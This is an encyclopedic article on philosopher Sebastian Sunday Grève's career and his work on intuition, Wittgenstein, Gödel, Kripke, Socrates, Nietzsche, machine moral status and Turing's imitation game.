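# Sebastian Sunday Grève: career and work on Wittgenstein, Turing and artificial intelligence

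## Education, university posts and editorial work

Sebastian Sunday Grève is a German philosopher who teaches at Peking University in Beijing. He trained as a Wittgenstein scholar and wrote his doctorate on intuition. His later papers on AI include one on Alan Turing's philosophy of AI, one on how a self-driving car should choose between accidents, and one defending strong AI (the idea that a machine could really have a mind, not just behave as if it had one) against the objection that only living things can have minds like ours. He has published under the names Greve, Sunday, Sunday-Grève and Sunday Grève, which makes his work a little harder to find.

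Grève's work returns often to Ludwig Wittgenstein and Alan Turing. Wittgenstein (1889–1951) was an Austrian-born philosopher who taught at Cambridge and wrote the *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* and the posthumously published *Philosophical Investigations*. In the *Investigations*, he examined how people use words in ordinary life and traced many philosophical problems to misunderstandings of how those words work.

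Alan Turing (1912–1954) was an English mathematician who in 1936 described the abstract computing machine that is still the basis of the theory of computation. In 1950 he proposed the imitation game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a human and a machine and tries to tell which is which. According to *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025), AI pioneers such as John McCarthy and Marvin Minsky took the game as a definition of their goal and never thought of running it.

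Sunday Grève received his BA in philosophy and German language and literature from Göttingen in 2011. He spent the final year of the degree at the Wittgenstein Archives in Bergen, Norway, where, according to his Peking University faculty profile, he wrote a thesis about Kripke and Wittgenstein on other minds.

It seems natural to say that I know I am in pain by feeling it, but know of your pain only through your wincing and your words. The problem of other minds is what then entitles me to think you feel anything. Arguing by analogy (I wince when it hurts, you wince, so it hurts you too) means generalising to billions of people from a single case. Wittgenstein raised the stranger difficulty that if I learned what pain is only from my own, it is unclear how I could even form the idea of a pain that I don't feel. The American philosopher Saul Kripke took this up in a 1982 book. Sunday Grève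 returned a decade later to the version of the problem in which a machine takes the place of the other person.

He graduated from Birkbeck, University of London, in 2014 with an MPhil thesis on Plato and Wittgenstein. His 2015 article, *The Importance of Understanding Each Other in Philosophy*, compares how Socrates, Plato and Wittgenstein did philosophy. It won the Royal Institute of Philosophy Essay Prize, according to an older Peking University profile.

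He then moved to Oxford, where he completed a DPhil (doctorate) in 2018, supervised by William Child and Timothy Williamson. Williamson, then Wykeham Professor of Logic, was a slightly surprising choice for someone with this background, since he holds that philosophy is a science, which Wittgenstein denied.

### Intuition and intuitive skill

In his doctoral thesis, *Skill and Scepticism*, Greve (2018) asks what intuition is and whether it can give anyone knowledge or justification. He begins by distinguishing an intuitive appearance, where something strikes a person as true, from an intuitive judgement, where the person goes along with it.

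His example is the café wall illusion, a drawing in which parallel grey lines look tilted. A psychologist asks two subjects whether the lines are parallel. The first immediately says no, an intuitive judgement that is wrong. The second suspects a trick, compares each line with the next, and says yes, though the lines still look tilted. The appearance and the judgement can't be the same thing, because the judgement can change while the appearance doesn't. Paradoxes show this for cases that don't involve eyesight, since an argument may still seem sound to someone who knows, from its impossible conclusion, that it isn't.

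The thesis concludes that these appearances should not be trusted very far, at least on "that which is really interesting". One reason is that people often have intuitions about a sentence or a described case, and a complicated description can seem to have one definite meaning when it has several or none. The other is that new cases keep arising, and nobody can tell in advance how new they are. Even an expert's intuition on a complex matter is therefore weak evidence.

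He holds that weak evidence is still evidence, and so disagrees with the philosopher Robert Cummins, who argued in 1998 that intuition is of no use to philosophy. Cummins reasoned that nobody should rely on an instrument without calibrating it. Calibrating intuition requires an independent way of getting at the truth, and anyone who has one no longer needs the intuition.

The reply is that calibration can go in small steps. Suppose two people consider ways a baker might share a cake among five people. They disagree about some, such as the baker eating the whole cake. One thinks this is fair because all five equally get nothing, while the other points out that it isn't a distribution. They work out whose reaction rested on a careless assumption, then move on to slightly different cases, with money instead of cake. They don't need a finished theory of fairness at any point.

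A critic could object that the two are only exchanging more intuitions. Grève anticipates this objection and claims only that the discussion needn't rest on the particular intuition being tested, even if it rests on others. That seems enough to escape the dilemma. But it doesn't show how well the procedure would work on a question philosophers actually dispute, and he concedes that disagreements get harder to settle as the cases get more complicated.

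The chapter on skill is the part of the thesis he went on to develop. He gave a lunchtime talk on it in 2019 and published the theory in the journal *Philosophia* four years later. Sunday Grève (2023), in *Intuitive Skill*, defines intuitive skill as a high level of ability at one of three things:

- getting things right intuitively;
- not getting things wrong intuitively;
- sceptical ability, meaning the ability to detect one's own false intuitions in time to avoid judging by them.

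In the talk *Intuitive Skill*, Sunday (2019) ranked the elements by what he called a principle of epistemic priority. On this principle, a person ideally gets everything right intuitively, failing that gets nothing wrong, and failing that at least makes no incorrect intuitive judgements.

Both the thesis and the talk illustrate this with a puzzle from the psychologist Shane Frederick. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 in total, and the bat costs one dollar more than the ball. How much is the ball? The answer is five cents, because if the ball costs *x* dollars, then *x* + (*x* + 1) = 1.10. Many people feel at once that it costs ten cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

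Three people can avoid this mistake in different ways. A cashier, who handles sums like this all day, immediately sees that the answer is five cents, which is the first ability. Someone who is thoroughly suspicious of puzzles has no immediate impression and works out the answer, which is the second. The third person feels drawn to ten cents, distrusts that impression, and checks it. All three can arrive at five cents, but only the cashier had a correct intuition.

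Calling the third person's achievement a skill of *intuition* is odd, because it looks more like a skill of overruling intuition. He has two answers. The first is that sceptical ability operates between the appearance and the judgement, so it is part of making intuitive judgements. The second is that, at its best, this ability is itself intuitive, a "meta-intuition". He borrows a comparison from Wittgenstein, who likened the practised philosopher to someone used to hunting for berries in a forest. Such a person pauses and senses a difficulty in the grass before seeing what it is. I think a critic would say the first answer is too broad, since it would also count checking the sum on a pocket calculator as part of intuitive judgement. The second is better, but it covers only people whose sceptical ability has become very good.

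According to the thesis, sceptical skill "primarily requires knowledge of the matter in question", together with knowledge about intuition and about one's own weaknesses. A more awkward problem is that people often have poor intuitions about a subject because they know little about it, and they are then badly placed to catch the errors. The idea works best when the warning comes from the situation. A chess player knows to be careful in an unfamiliar opening or when short of time, and nearly everyone knows to discount an advertisement.

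The theory is mostly useful to psychologists as a way to reconcile findings that seem to conflict. In research on "naturalistic decision-making", fire commanders made good decisions by intuition, and nurses spotted infections in newborn babies before blood tests came back positive. Research in the "heuristics and biases" tradition, which goes back to Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, has found that experts make mistakes on questions in their own field. Both sets of findings can be true if intuitive skill has several parts. The theory is conceptual and comes with no new experiments, so psychologists still have to find out how well anyone can train the third ability.

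### Peking and the conversations with Williamson

After his doctorate he stayed at Oxford as a stipendiary lecturer at Christ Church. He joined Peking University in 2019 as an assistant professor and a fellow of its Institute of Foreign Philosophy, and has been a tenured associate professor since 2026. Wang (2020), in *What are online lessons at PKU like?*, describes him teaching contemporary analytic philosophy from home in the first spring of the pandemic, through recorded lectures and weekly online seminars. He later added courses on AI. He spent 2020–21 as a fellow of the Berggruen Institute's China Center.

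A lecture that Williamson gave at Peking led to three exchanges between him and Sunday Grève in *The Philosophers' Magazine*. In each, Sunday Grève raises a difficulty in a page or two, and Williamson answers at greater length.

In *Philosophy and Common Sense I* (Sunday-Grève and Williamson, 2021), Williamson starts from the view that philosophy is a natural thing to do and requires only curiosity and common sense. In the first exchange, Sunday-Grève, his former student, asks what role common sense plays. Williamson defines it as widely shared knowledge, belief and methods of finding things out. But curiosity is an appetite for knowledge, and a creature with that appetite presumably already has some knowledge and some means of getting more, so curiosity alone might be enough. Cats and dogs are curious too, which raises the question of whether they can do philosophy.

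Williamson doesn't accept that an appetite for knowledge automatically presupposes knowledge (an animal can have an appetite for sex before it has had any), though he agrees that the two normally come together. He answers the question about animals by appealing to language. A cat can wonder where the mouse has gone, because that question is closely tied to what she can see and do, but she cannot wonder what space is. He adds that philosophers need words to test one another's answers. This adds to the original account, since it means that curiosity and common sense are not enough without a developed language.

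They disagree most plainly in the second exchange. Sunday Grève pictures thinking as a negotiation between the voice of curiosity, which pushes towards ever more abstract theory, and the voice of common sense, which resists. He thinks an individual thinker should keep the two roughly in balance, but a whole profession might do better with a division of labour, in which some philosophers speak for common sense, others speak for radical and sceptical views, and a third group specialises in moderation. He wonders whether philosophy departments should encourage generalists to take on that last job.

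In Sunday-Grève and Williamson (2022), *Philosophy and Common Sense 2*, Williamson rejects the idea that curiosity is opposed to common sense. He argues that curiosity leads to common-sense inquiry as hunger leads to eating. He also separates curiosity from scepticism, because someone who thinks that knowledge is impossible has no reason to look for it. Common sense is instead corrected by a "local" scepticism about particular beliefs, which comes from learning new things. For example, people gave up the belief that the sun goes round the earth because better theories of the heavens conflicted with it.

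This is hard to dispute given Williamson's definitions. Still, in the astronomy case, curiosity led people into conflict with something nearly everybody believed, and that is at least part of what Sunday Grève meant by two voices. The local scepticism that Williamson recommends is also close to the sceptical skill described in the thesis.

In the last exchange, Williamson calls philosophy a non-natural science, like mathematics, and is unwilling to define it further. Sunday Grève is surprised by this, since Williamson gives crisp accounts of everything else, and suggests that the honest name for the view is "scientism". He means this more as an invitation to defend the label than as an insult.

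Williamson declines the label because the word usually means an *excessive* belief in science. He counts any systematic, critical, evidence-based inquiry as a science, including history. On how to define philosophy, he says people recognise it by its likeness or connection to clear examples such as Plato's *Republic*, much as they recognise a city by its likeness to London or Paris. He also disputes Wittgenstein's view that philosophical questions dissolve once clarified. In Sunday-Grève and Williamson (2022), *Philosophy and Common Sense 3*, he replies that the supposed clarifications usually turn out to be weak arguments that rest on dogmas about meaning. Sunday Grève, who had by then worked on Wittgenstein for years, does not get another turn to respond.

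### Edited books, a new journal and two monographs

Sunday Grève and Jakub Mácha edited *Wittgenstein and the Creativity of Language* (2016), which covers Wittgenstein's account of how people extend language and his own inventive use of it. It includes a chapter on Gödel that Sunday Grève co-wrote. He and James Conant edited *Wittgenstein on Philosophy, Objectivity, and Meaning* (Cambridge University Press, 2019), which applies Wittgenstein's ideas to current debates about knowledge, language and philosophical method. According to his PhilPeople page, he also edits four categories on intuition for PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical writing.

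His largest project is the *Chinese Journal of Philosophy*, an English-language journal that Oxford University Press is to publish for Peking University's philosophy department. The Berggruen Institute calls him the journal's founding editor-in-chief. More precisely, according to the journal's own page, he is one of five editors-in-chief and one of the four members of the founding committee. Williamson sits on the advisory board.

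The journal will accept work from all areas of philosophy, with a special interest in research that makes different traditions more useful to one another. It will be free to read and to publish in. The editors planned to open the website in November 2026 and publish the first articles in 2027, so no issue has appeared yet. To speed up refereeing, the rules require editors to invite several referees at once, give them a short deadline, and decide as soon as two reports are in. The editors-in-chief may publish only editorials in the journal.

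He is also writing two monographs for Cambridge University Press, one on Socrates and one on Turing. The Berggruen Institute's profile of him describes both as work in progress, and neither is among the publications on his PhilPeople page.

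## Work on Wittgenstein, logic and mathematics

Sunday Grève (2018), in *Logic and Philosophy of Logic in Wittgenstein*, argues that Wittgenstein never turned away from logic. Forsberg (2023), in *Logic – Grammar – Logic*, describes the view that he did as one of the most commonly shared views about him. Readers usually divide his career in two. In the *Tractatus*, he held that philosophical problems come from misunderstanding the logic of our language, and he used the new formal logic of Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell to clear them up. In the *Investigations*, he described how people actually talk, and he called his subject grammar.

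### Language-games as logic

Some scholars already accepted that the later Wittgenstein *thought about* logic. İlham Dilman wrote in 1970 that logic was always one of Wittgenstein's chief interests, but added that this didn't include constructing formal systems, which Wittgenstein warned against. Sunday Grève thinks this addition is misleading because, in his view, Wittgenstein objected to some uses of formal systems but kept building his own.

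The argument begins with two uses of the word "logic", which can mean either a tool, such as Frege's notation, or what the tool is used to investigate, which is how a language works. People go wrong when they treat the tool as a standard that language has to meet. Aristotle's logic excludes contradictions, for example, but someone who answers "yes and no" to "Do you love me?" communicates something by contradicting himself.

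Sunday Grève finds in the *Tractatus* an early example of a good tool, one that clarifies a thought without starting new arguments about the tool itself. It is a diagram that replaces the signs for "and" and "not" with lines between Ts and Fs (for true and false). He applies it to the sentence "It is not true that Wittgenstein threatened and Popper did not provoke." The diagram shows that this can be true even if Wittgenstein threatened, provided that Popper provoked. He then suggests that the speaker may have meant that Popper "definitely provoked". The diagram does not support that reading, since the sentence is also true if there was neither a threat nor a provocation.

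The later version of the tool is the language-game, Wittgenstein's term for a use of words together with the activity it belongs to. The most developed one in the *Investigations* is in section 2, where a builder calls out "block", "pillar", "slab" or "beam", and his assistant brings the stone he has learnt to bring at that call. Wittgenstein asks the reader to imagine that these four words are the whole language.

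On Sunday Grève's reading, Wittgenstein uses the builders to clarify the thought that words stand for things. Most people find this thought obvious, and Sunday Grève says he is convinced of it himself, but it isn't clear what it means. Wittgenstein therefore constructs a tiny language for which it is true and invites a comparison with ours. In section 8 he adds number words, colour samples, and the words "this" and "there", and it becomes much harder to say what each word stands for. In section 1 he had described a shopkeeper who receives a slip marked "five red apples" and counts up to five, taking an apple at each number. Nothing the shopkeeper does with "five" involves an object that the word names, and Sunday Grève reads this case as designed to make the thought false.

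Language-games can be used for logical work, much as models are. A logician who wants to know what a formula commits people to will look for a model in which it holds and another in which it fails. Sunday Grève names three features that let a language-game serve this purpose: it is simple enough to take in at once, it includes the activity as well as the words, and it serves as an object of comparison, so it needn't resemble the language under study.

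Wittgenstein's student Rush Rhees objected that nobody could have the builders' language as their only language. Sunday Grève replies that a language-game is like a possible world in modal logic (the logic of possibility and necessity), because it contains whatever its inventor stipulates. On this view, asking how the builders manage at home is asking for a different model. He acknowledges that the reply depends on the stipulation being consistent, and Rhees's doubt was roughly whether four calls on a building site could be a *language* at all.

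A more general worry is that Wittgenstein never says what a language-game is or gives any rules for constructing one. He raises this objection himself in section 65. He answers that no single feature is common to everything we call a game, and that we explain the word perfectly well by giving examples. Sunday Grève extends this answer to language-games because the problems they are meant to solve are so varied, though he leaves open which problems those are.

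I think the paper shows that Wittgenstein went on doing something continuous with his early logic. Its claim that the builders' game is a new system of *formal* logic is less convincing, since a formal logic normally specifies what follows from what, and the builders never infer anything. Oskari Kuusela has defended a similar reading in *Wittgenstein on Logic as the Method of Philosophy*. In his review of the book, Stern describes the relation between Wittgenstein's early and late methods as a central point of disagreement among interpreters.

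### Gödel's theorem and the use of a sentence

Philosophy of mathematics is a small part of Sunday Grève's work, and Peking University does not list it among his research interests. His main publication in the area is a chapter on Wittgenstein and Gödel, written with Wolfgang Kienzler. The chapter began as a translation of a shortened version of an article Kienzler published in German in 2008, and grew into a separate piece.

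The Austrian logician Kurt Gödel published his first incompleteness theorem in 1931. It concerns formal systems, in which a proof is a list of formulas that anyone can check mechanically against fixed rules. According to the theorem, if such a system is consistent and can express basic arithmetic, some arithmetical sentence can be neither proved nor disproved in it. Gödel's example was the system of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Russell and Alfred North Whitehead had tried to derive mathematics from logic.

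He constructed the sentence, which Wittgenstein calls P, as follows:

1. Gödel gave every formula and every proof in the system its own code number.
2. Checking a proof then becomes a calculation. "Number *x* codes a proof of formula number *y*" is a relation between numbers, and the system can express it. It can therefore also express "no number codes a proof of formula number *y*", which amounts to saying that the formula is unprovable.
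3. Some formulas have a gap where a number can go. One of them reads: "Put *n* into the gap in formula number *n*, and the result is unprovable." Here *n* marks the gap. This formula has a code number too, which we can call *q*.
4. Now put *q* into the gap. The new sentence states that putting *q* into formula number *q* gives something unprovable. But what it gives is this very sentence, P.

If the system proved P, some number would code that proof. The system could prove this by calculation, and it would then prove not-P as well. So if the system is consistent, it does not prove P. Then no number codes a proof of P, which is what P states, so P is true. To show that the system can't prove not-P either, Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency. The American logician J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936 by using a more complicated sentence.

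Wittgenstein discussed all this in twenty short sections, most of them written in 1937. His editors published them in 1956 as an appendix in *Remarks on the Foundations of Mathematics*. Many readers thought he had misunderstood the theorem. *Wittgenstein on Gödelian ‘Incompleteness’, Proofs and Mathematical Practice* (Kienzler and Sunday Grève 2016) replies that he knew the technical details and deliberately left them out. Wittgenstein grants that the proof is formally correct, never mentions Gödel, and asks what anyone could do with P.

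In the appendix, an unnamed Gödelian claims that a certain sentence is true but unprovable in Russell's system. Wittgenstein asks what "true" means here. To call a sentence true within Russell's system is just to assert it, and the only sentences asserted there are the axioms and those that have a proof. In that sense, no sentence is true but unprovable. If "true" means true in another system, there obviously are such sentences, and their existence is unsurprising.

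Kienzler and Sunday Grève then assume that mathematics consists entirely of proofs, so P belongs to mathematics only if someone proves it. But once someone has proved it, they argue, we can hardly go on reading it as "P is unprovable", and we would have to give up either the proof or the reading.

They also compare P with an unprovability result that does have a use. Mathematicians have shown that there is no general method for dividing an angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass, which gives people a good reason to stop looking for one. Nobody had been trying to prove P before Gödel constructed it, so there was no search for a proof to stop. Wittgenstein likens asserting P to announcing that certain principles of architecture require a fancy chalet on Mount Everest. The authors conclude that P has no useful function in ordinary mathematics.

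Gödel replied in a 1972 letter to the mathematician Karl Menger. He wrote that Wittgenstein had treated as a logical paradox a theorem in an "absolutely uncontroversial part of mathematics", elementary number theory. P states that no number has a certain property, which can be defined in terms of addition and multiplication. Later work showed that such a sentence can be written as the claim that a particular equation has no solution in whole numbers. Someone who had never heard of code numbers could understand that claim and wonder whether it was true.

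This reply also avoids the dilemma, because "unprovable" always means unprovable in a particular system. Mathematicians can prove P in a stronger system than Russell's without contradicting the reading of P as "unprovable in Russell's system". Wittgenstein himself insists on asking "provable in what system?", so it is odd that the dilemma depends on omitting that question.

Wittgenstein would probably not have accepted the reply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wittgenstein’s Philosophy of Mathematics*, he held from the *Tractatus* until at least 1944 that mathematical propositions are not real propositions. But on that view "2 × 2 = 4" isn't one either, so the objection applies equally to P and to ordinary arithmetic. P was useless for ordinary calculation but very useful to logicians, since it showed that no single consistent system of this kind could settle every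 question in arithmetic. Kienzler and Sunday Grève would count this as a philosophical use. Their evidence doesn't quite support the strongest form of their claim, that P *could not* have a function, because they show only that Wittgenstein tried several ways of giving it one and none worked.

Other Wittgenstein scholars disagree about what he was attacking. Kienzler and Sunday Grève sort them into three main groups:

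- Stuart Shanker takes him to question Gödel's interpretation of P.
- Juliet Floyd tries to make his account compatible with Gödel's, and sees a strong analogy with dividing the angle.
- Victor Rodych, Timothy Bays and Mark Steiner, with most other commentators, think he was criticising the proof itself.

Francesco Berto has also compared Wittgenstein's view with paraconsistent logic, which tolerates some contradictions. Kienzler and Sunday Grève reject the comparison. They think Wittgenstein was more inclined to say that P isn't a well-formed part of Russell's system. That claim about the system is hard to defend, because Gödel constructed P according to the system's rules for forming sentences.

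### Socrates and deep disagreement

The appendix on Gödel is mostly a dialogue, and so is much of the *Investigations*. According to the PhilPeople summary of *Method and Morality*, published in *Synthese* in 2025, Sunday Grève argues that Wittgenstein's later practice elaborates the Socratic elenchus, a method of testing a person's beliefs by question and answer.

In Plato's *Laches*, for example, the general Laches says that courage is endurance. Socrates gets him to agree that courage is always admirable, and then that foolish endurance is not. The three beliefs can't all be true. Laches concludes that his definition is false, though the argument shows only that at least one of the three is. The method also requires him to say what he really believes, since otherwise the contradiction wouldn't be between his own beliefs.

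Sunday Grève describes the elenchus as essentially a search for deep disagreement, and credits Wittgenstein with new methods for uncovering and resolving it. His paper on logic gives a good example of how apparent agreement can hide such disagreement. Russell read the *Tractatus* twice and told Wittgenstein that he strongly agreed with the remark that philosophy aims at the logical clarification of thoughts. In Sunday Grève's view, the two men disagreed deeply about that remark because they had different ideas of what logic was. A language-game could help in such a case by giving both sides something simple to compare their words with.

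The claim that such disagreements can be resolved is controversial. The philosopher Robert Fogelin argued in 1985 that deep disagreements, by their nature, cannot be resolved rationally, and he too attributed his view to Wittgenstein. Godden and Brenner discuss his view in *Wittgenstein and the Logic of Deep Disagreement*.

Sunday Grève also argues that the method necessarily raises moral questions. This is easy to see with Laches, a soldier who has to live by whatever he thinks courage is, but harder to see with the builders or P.

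The main objection to comparing Wittgenstein with Socrates is that Wittgenstein seems to have disliked what Socrates was doing. Socrates wants a definition and won't accept a list of examples, while Wittgenstein, in the passage on games, says that examples are a good explanation. Klagge (2022), in *Wittgenstein vs. Socrates*, accordingly places him on Plato's side against Socrates. Kuusela, in *Wittgenstein's reception of Socrates*, points out that Wittgenstein included none of his critical remarks about Socrates from the 1930s in the *Investigations*. He thinks Wittgenstein came to see that a philosopher could use definitions in a Socratic way without claiming that they capture an essence. This helps Sunday Grève's case, which concerns cross-examination more than the definitions it was meant to produce.

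### Kripke and Wittgenstein on names

In another 2025 paper on Wittgenstein, *Kripke and Wittgenstein on proper names*, Sunday Grève argues that the two philosophers, whom many regard as opposites, give fundamentally the same account of names.

Saul Kripke set out his account in lectures in 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*, where he attacked the description theory, on which a name means something like "the person who did such-and-such". His best-known example is about Gödel. Many people know only that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem. Kripke imagined that an unknown man called Schmidt had really proved it and that Gödel had stolen the manuscript. On the description theory, these people would then have been talking about Schmidt whenever they said "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they would have been talking about Gödel and had a false belief about him.

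He proposed instead that someone first gives a person a name, and others then learn it from one another, each intending to refer to the same person as before. The name refers through this chain, whatever the speakers believe about the person. He also called names "rigid designators", meaning that a name picks out the same individual in every possible situation where that individual exists. The description "the man who proved the theorem" is not rigid, because someone else might have proved it.

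The claim that Wittgenstein agreed is surprising partly because Kripke quoted him as an example of the view under attack. In section 79 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein considers what people mean by "Moses". They might say the man who led the Israelites through the wilderness, or the man whom Pharaoh's daughter took out of the Nile as a child, and they would fall back on one description if another failed. This looks like a description theory with a loose bundle in place of a single description. Gustafsson, Kuusela and Mácha (2024) report in *Engaging Kripke with Wittgenstein* that some of Wittgenstein's followers, in turn, portray Kripke as an extreme defender of the picture of language that Wittgenstein was trying to undermine with the example of the builders.

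Sunday Grève had already argued in "Real Names", his chapter of that book, that Wittgenstein and Kripke both reject the description theory and treat names as rigid. He also suggests that rigidity is a general test of whether a word is a name, a claim Kripke was unwilling to make. In the 2025 paper, according to PhilPeople, he argues that Wittgenstein's later philosophy contains all the key ingredients of Kripke's main argument. If so, historians may have to reassess a significant part of recent English-language philosophy.

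Panu Raatikainen, another contributor to the 2024 book, also thinks that followers on both sides have exaggerated the differences. Others in the book find real incompatibilities. The example they use most is the standard metre, the bar in Paris that once defined the unit. Wittgenstein says we can neither say nor deny that it is one metre long. Kripke says that it is one metre long but might not have been, since someone could have heated it.

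I think the passage on Moses is the bigger obstacle. Kripke holds that *every* description a speaker associates with a name could be false of its bearer, and the name would still refer to him. Wittgenstein's speaker always has another description to use when one fails, and Wittgenstein doesn't say there what happens when they all fail. Sunday Grève's reading works if the descriptions only help speakers explain whom they mean, but if they are what makes "Moses" a name for Moses, Wittgenstein's account differs from Kripke's.

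## Writing on Turing, Nietzsche and self-driving cars

Sunday Grève began publishing on machines in 2021, the year his fellowship at the Berggruen Institute's China Center ended. His first piece was a short essay on Nietzsche and the moral status of machines. He followed it with an essay on Turing for the magazine *Aeon* in 2022, a paper on artificial forms of life in 2023, one on self-driving cars in 2024, and a second study of Turing in 2025. He has also defended the possibility of machine minds, and *Can Machines Be Conscious?*, which he wrote with Yu, does so for general readers. His courses at Peking University include AI ethics, the philosophy of AI, and an introduction to philosophy.

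### What kind of life with machines

Many writers on the ethics of machines ask whether a conscious machine would deserve moral consideration. In *Nietzsche and the Machines* (2021), Sunday Grève dismisses much of this discussion as "highbrow moralism". A moralist, as he uses the word, is extremely prone to judging that other people ought to behave differently, whether in a queue or over climate change. A highbrow moralist also assumes that some capacity, such as consciousness or the ability to feel pain, determines whether a thing deserves moral consideration, and that its moral status is a fact to be discovered.

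He thinks arguments of this kind persuade hardly anyone. Even if everyone agreed that whatever can suffer deserves consideration, they would still have to find out whether a particular machine suffers, which requires knowing what suffering is. He points to the campaign for animal rights, where he thinks the few advances came from activists on the ground rather than academic arguments. This separates activism from academic argument too sharply, because the philosopher Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* (1975), which argued that the capacity to suffer is what counts, helped to start the modern movement.

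His deeper objection is that nobody knows whether morality is as definite as these writers suppose. Morality might sometimes be more like a game that children make up as they go along. Most of the rules are old, but people can reform some and may have to invent others for new technology. In that case, people could decide the moral status of machines rather than discover it.

Sunday Grève brings in Nietzsche because Nietzsche thought European culture needed new values after the decline of Christianity, and ranked the affirmation of life very high among them. He quotes Nietzsche's thought experiment about a demon who tells you that you will live your life again, exactly as it was, innumerable times. You might curse the demon or long for nothing more. Sunday Grève points out that the argument about machines doesn't depend on Nietzsche's theory of morality. He uses Nietzsche mostly as an example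 of someone who didn't take the existing list of values as final.

In the essay, Sunday Grève also warns that if people "discovered" that every machine with a certain capacity has full human rights, it would be immoral to stop these machines from flourishing, even if this led to human extinction. That doesn't follow, since human rights already limit one another, and nobody's right to flourish includes a right to wipe out everyone else. The comparison with a game is also imperfect, because children who make up a game are all players, whereas the machines would have no say in the rules. If a machine could suffer, it is hard to see how a human decision could make its suffering unimportant. Sunday Grève can reply that he claims only that we don't know, but that leaves open whether the matter is ours to decide.

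In 2021 he called machines "neither particularly smart nor charming", but he expected some people to choose them as carers, friends and lovers, and a growing number to want rights for them. He predicted that this would lead to a machine rights movement, probably more powerful than the animal rights movement. He wants intellectuals to help people work out what sort of life with machines they really want, though he doesn't say what sort he would choose.

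### Turing's definitions

Sunday Grève (2022), in *AI's first philosopher*, credits Turing with anticipating ideas from both main approaches to AI. One gives a machine explicit logical rules, and the other trains a network of simple units loosely modelled on the brain. His 2025 paper, *Turing's Philosophy of AI*, is about Turing's philosophical method. According to PhilPeople, it argues that Turing typically introduced "a conceptual device rooted in common sense" to define a basic term precisely, such as "computer", "learning" or "thinking".

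The clearest case is "computer", which in 1936 normally meant a person who did calculations by following rules. Turing wanted to define which real numbers anyone could compute given unlimited time and paper, so he needed an exact account of what following rules involves. He pictured a person calculating, who looks at a few symbols at a time, is in one of a limited number of states of mind, and then does one small thing, such as writing a symbol or looking at the next place on the paper.

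A machine could do all of this. Turing's imaginary one has an endless tape divided into squares. It scans one square at a time, and a table of rules fixes what it does next. If we write numbers as rows of strokes, a machine that adds one needs only two rules:

- on a stroke, move one square to the right;
- on a blank square, print a stroke and stop.

If the machine starts at the left end of three strokes, it leaves four. A real number is computable if some machine of this type can go on printing its digits forever.

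So far, each task needs its own machine. But Turing saw that he could also write a machine's table of rules on the tape, as symbols. A single "universal" machine can then read any other machine's table and do whatever that machine would do. In *AI's first philosopher*, Sunday Grève calls this the stored-program design and notes that Turing had it twelve years before anyone built a modern computer.

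Turing's definition was very successful. Gödel wrote in 1963 that Turing's work had made precise the idea of a formal system, on which Gödel's own theorem depends. Other logicians had proposed definitions that turned out to be equivalent, but Turing's was easier to accept because readers could see that it matched what a person does when calculating with a pencil. This supports Sunday Grève's emphasis on common sense.

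Since the program is on the tape, the machine can change it. Sunday Grève also infers from this that the machine could in principle learn, without help, to do anything it is able to do. This is true in a rather weak sense. A machine that wrote out every possible program in turn would eventually write the right one, but it would also have to identify it. Checking a program can be as hard as finding it, because Turing proved in the same 1936 paper that no machine can determine, for every other machine, whether it will ever print a given symbol.

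Turing later used the schoolchild as a model for machine learning. In 1950 he suggested that, instead of programming an adult's mind, people might build something simpler and educate it. A punishment would make the machine less likely to repeat what it had just done, and a reward would make it more likely. This draws on a familiar part of raising children to give "learning" a meaning that engineers can use.

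### The imitation game and its interpreters

The device for "thinking" is the imitation game. Turing first described it as a party game in which an interrogator puts written questions to a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing then asked what would happen if a machine took the man's part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* describes a version in which the machine tries to pass as the person, and the person tries to help the interrogator.

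The interrogator may ask about anything. In one of Turing's examples, the player declines to write a sonnet, saying it never could write poetry. Being too good at arithmetic could also give a machine away. When asked to add 34957 to 70764, the player waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by 100.

Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the players correctly after five minutes. Machines reached that level somewhat later than he predicted. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported five-minute games in which interrogators took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time. *Four myths about Turing’s view of intelligence and his test* (2025) rejects the claim that recent GPT models have passed Turing's test. This is consistent with Jones and Bergen's result, because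 Turing offered the 70 per cent figure as a forecast and never called it a pass mark for thinking.

Scholars disagree about whether Turing meant the imitation game as a definition, and his own words seem to count against Sunday Grève's reading. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) remarks that the question "Can machines think?" should begin with definitions, but he doesn't give any. He argues that if ordinary usage settled what the words mean, a Gallup poll could answer the question, an idea he calls absurd. "Instead of attempting such a definition", he replaces the question with one about the game. In a BBC discussion two years later, he again said that he didn't want to define thinking.

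One defence of Sunday Grève is that Turing rejected only a definition based on ordinary usage. He had good reason to, since the Oxford dictionary of the time contrasted a machine with a being that has life, consciousness and will, which made a thinking machine close to a contradiction in terms. He could still draw on common sense in another way, because in daily life we credit other people with thoughts largely based on what they say. Turing's game lets the judge rely on conversation without seeing or hearing the speaker.

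But a definition of thinking should also exclude what isn't thinking. Turing allowed that a machine might think in a way so unlike ours that it would do badly at the imitation game, so winning could at most be sufficient for thinking. His definition of a computable number does exclude cases, since a number is not computable if no machine of his type can print its digits. So "thinking" fits the pattern less well than "computer" does.

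In *Turing's Conceptual Engineering* (2022), Miłkowski takes a view close to Sunday Grève's. Conceptual engineering means deliberately redesigning a concept for some purpose, which here is to understand thinking in computational terms. Miłkowski compares Turing's imitation game to a precising definition, which sharpens a vague word while keeping its core, as when a law sets adulthood at eighteen. The two differ mostly in emphasis, with Miłkowski stressing what the new concept is for and Sunday Grève the common sense behind it.

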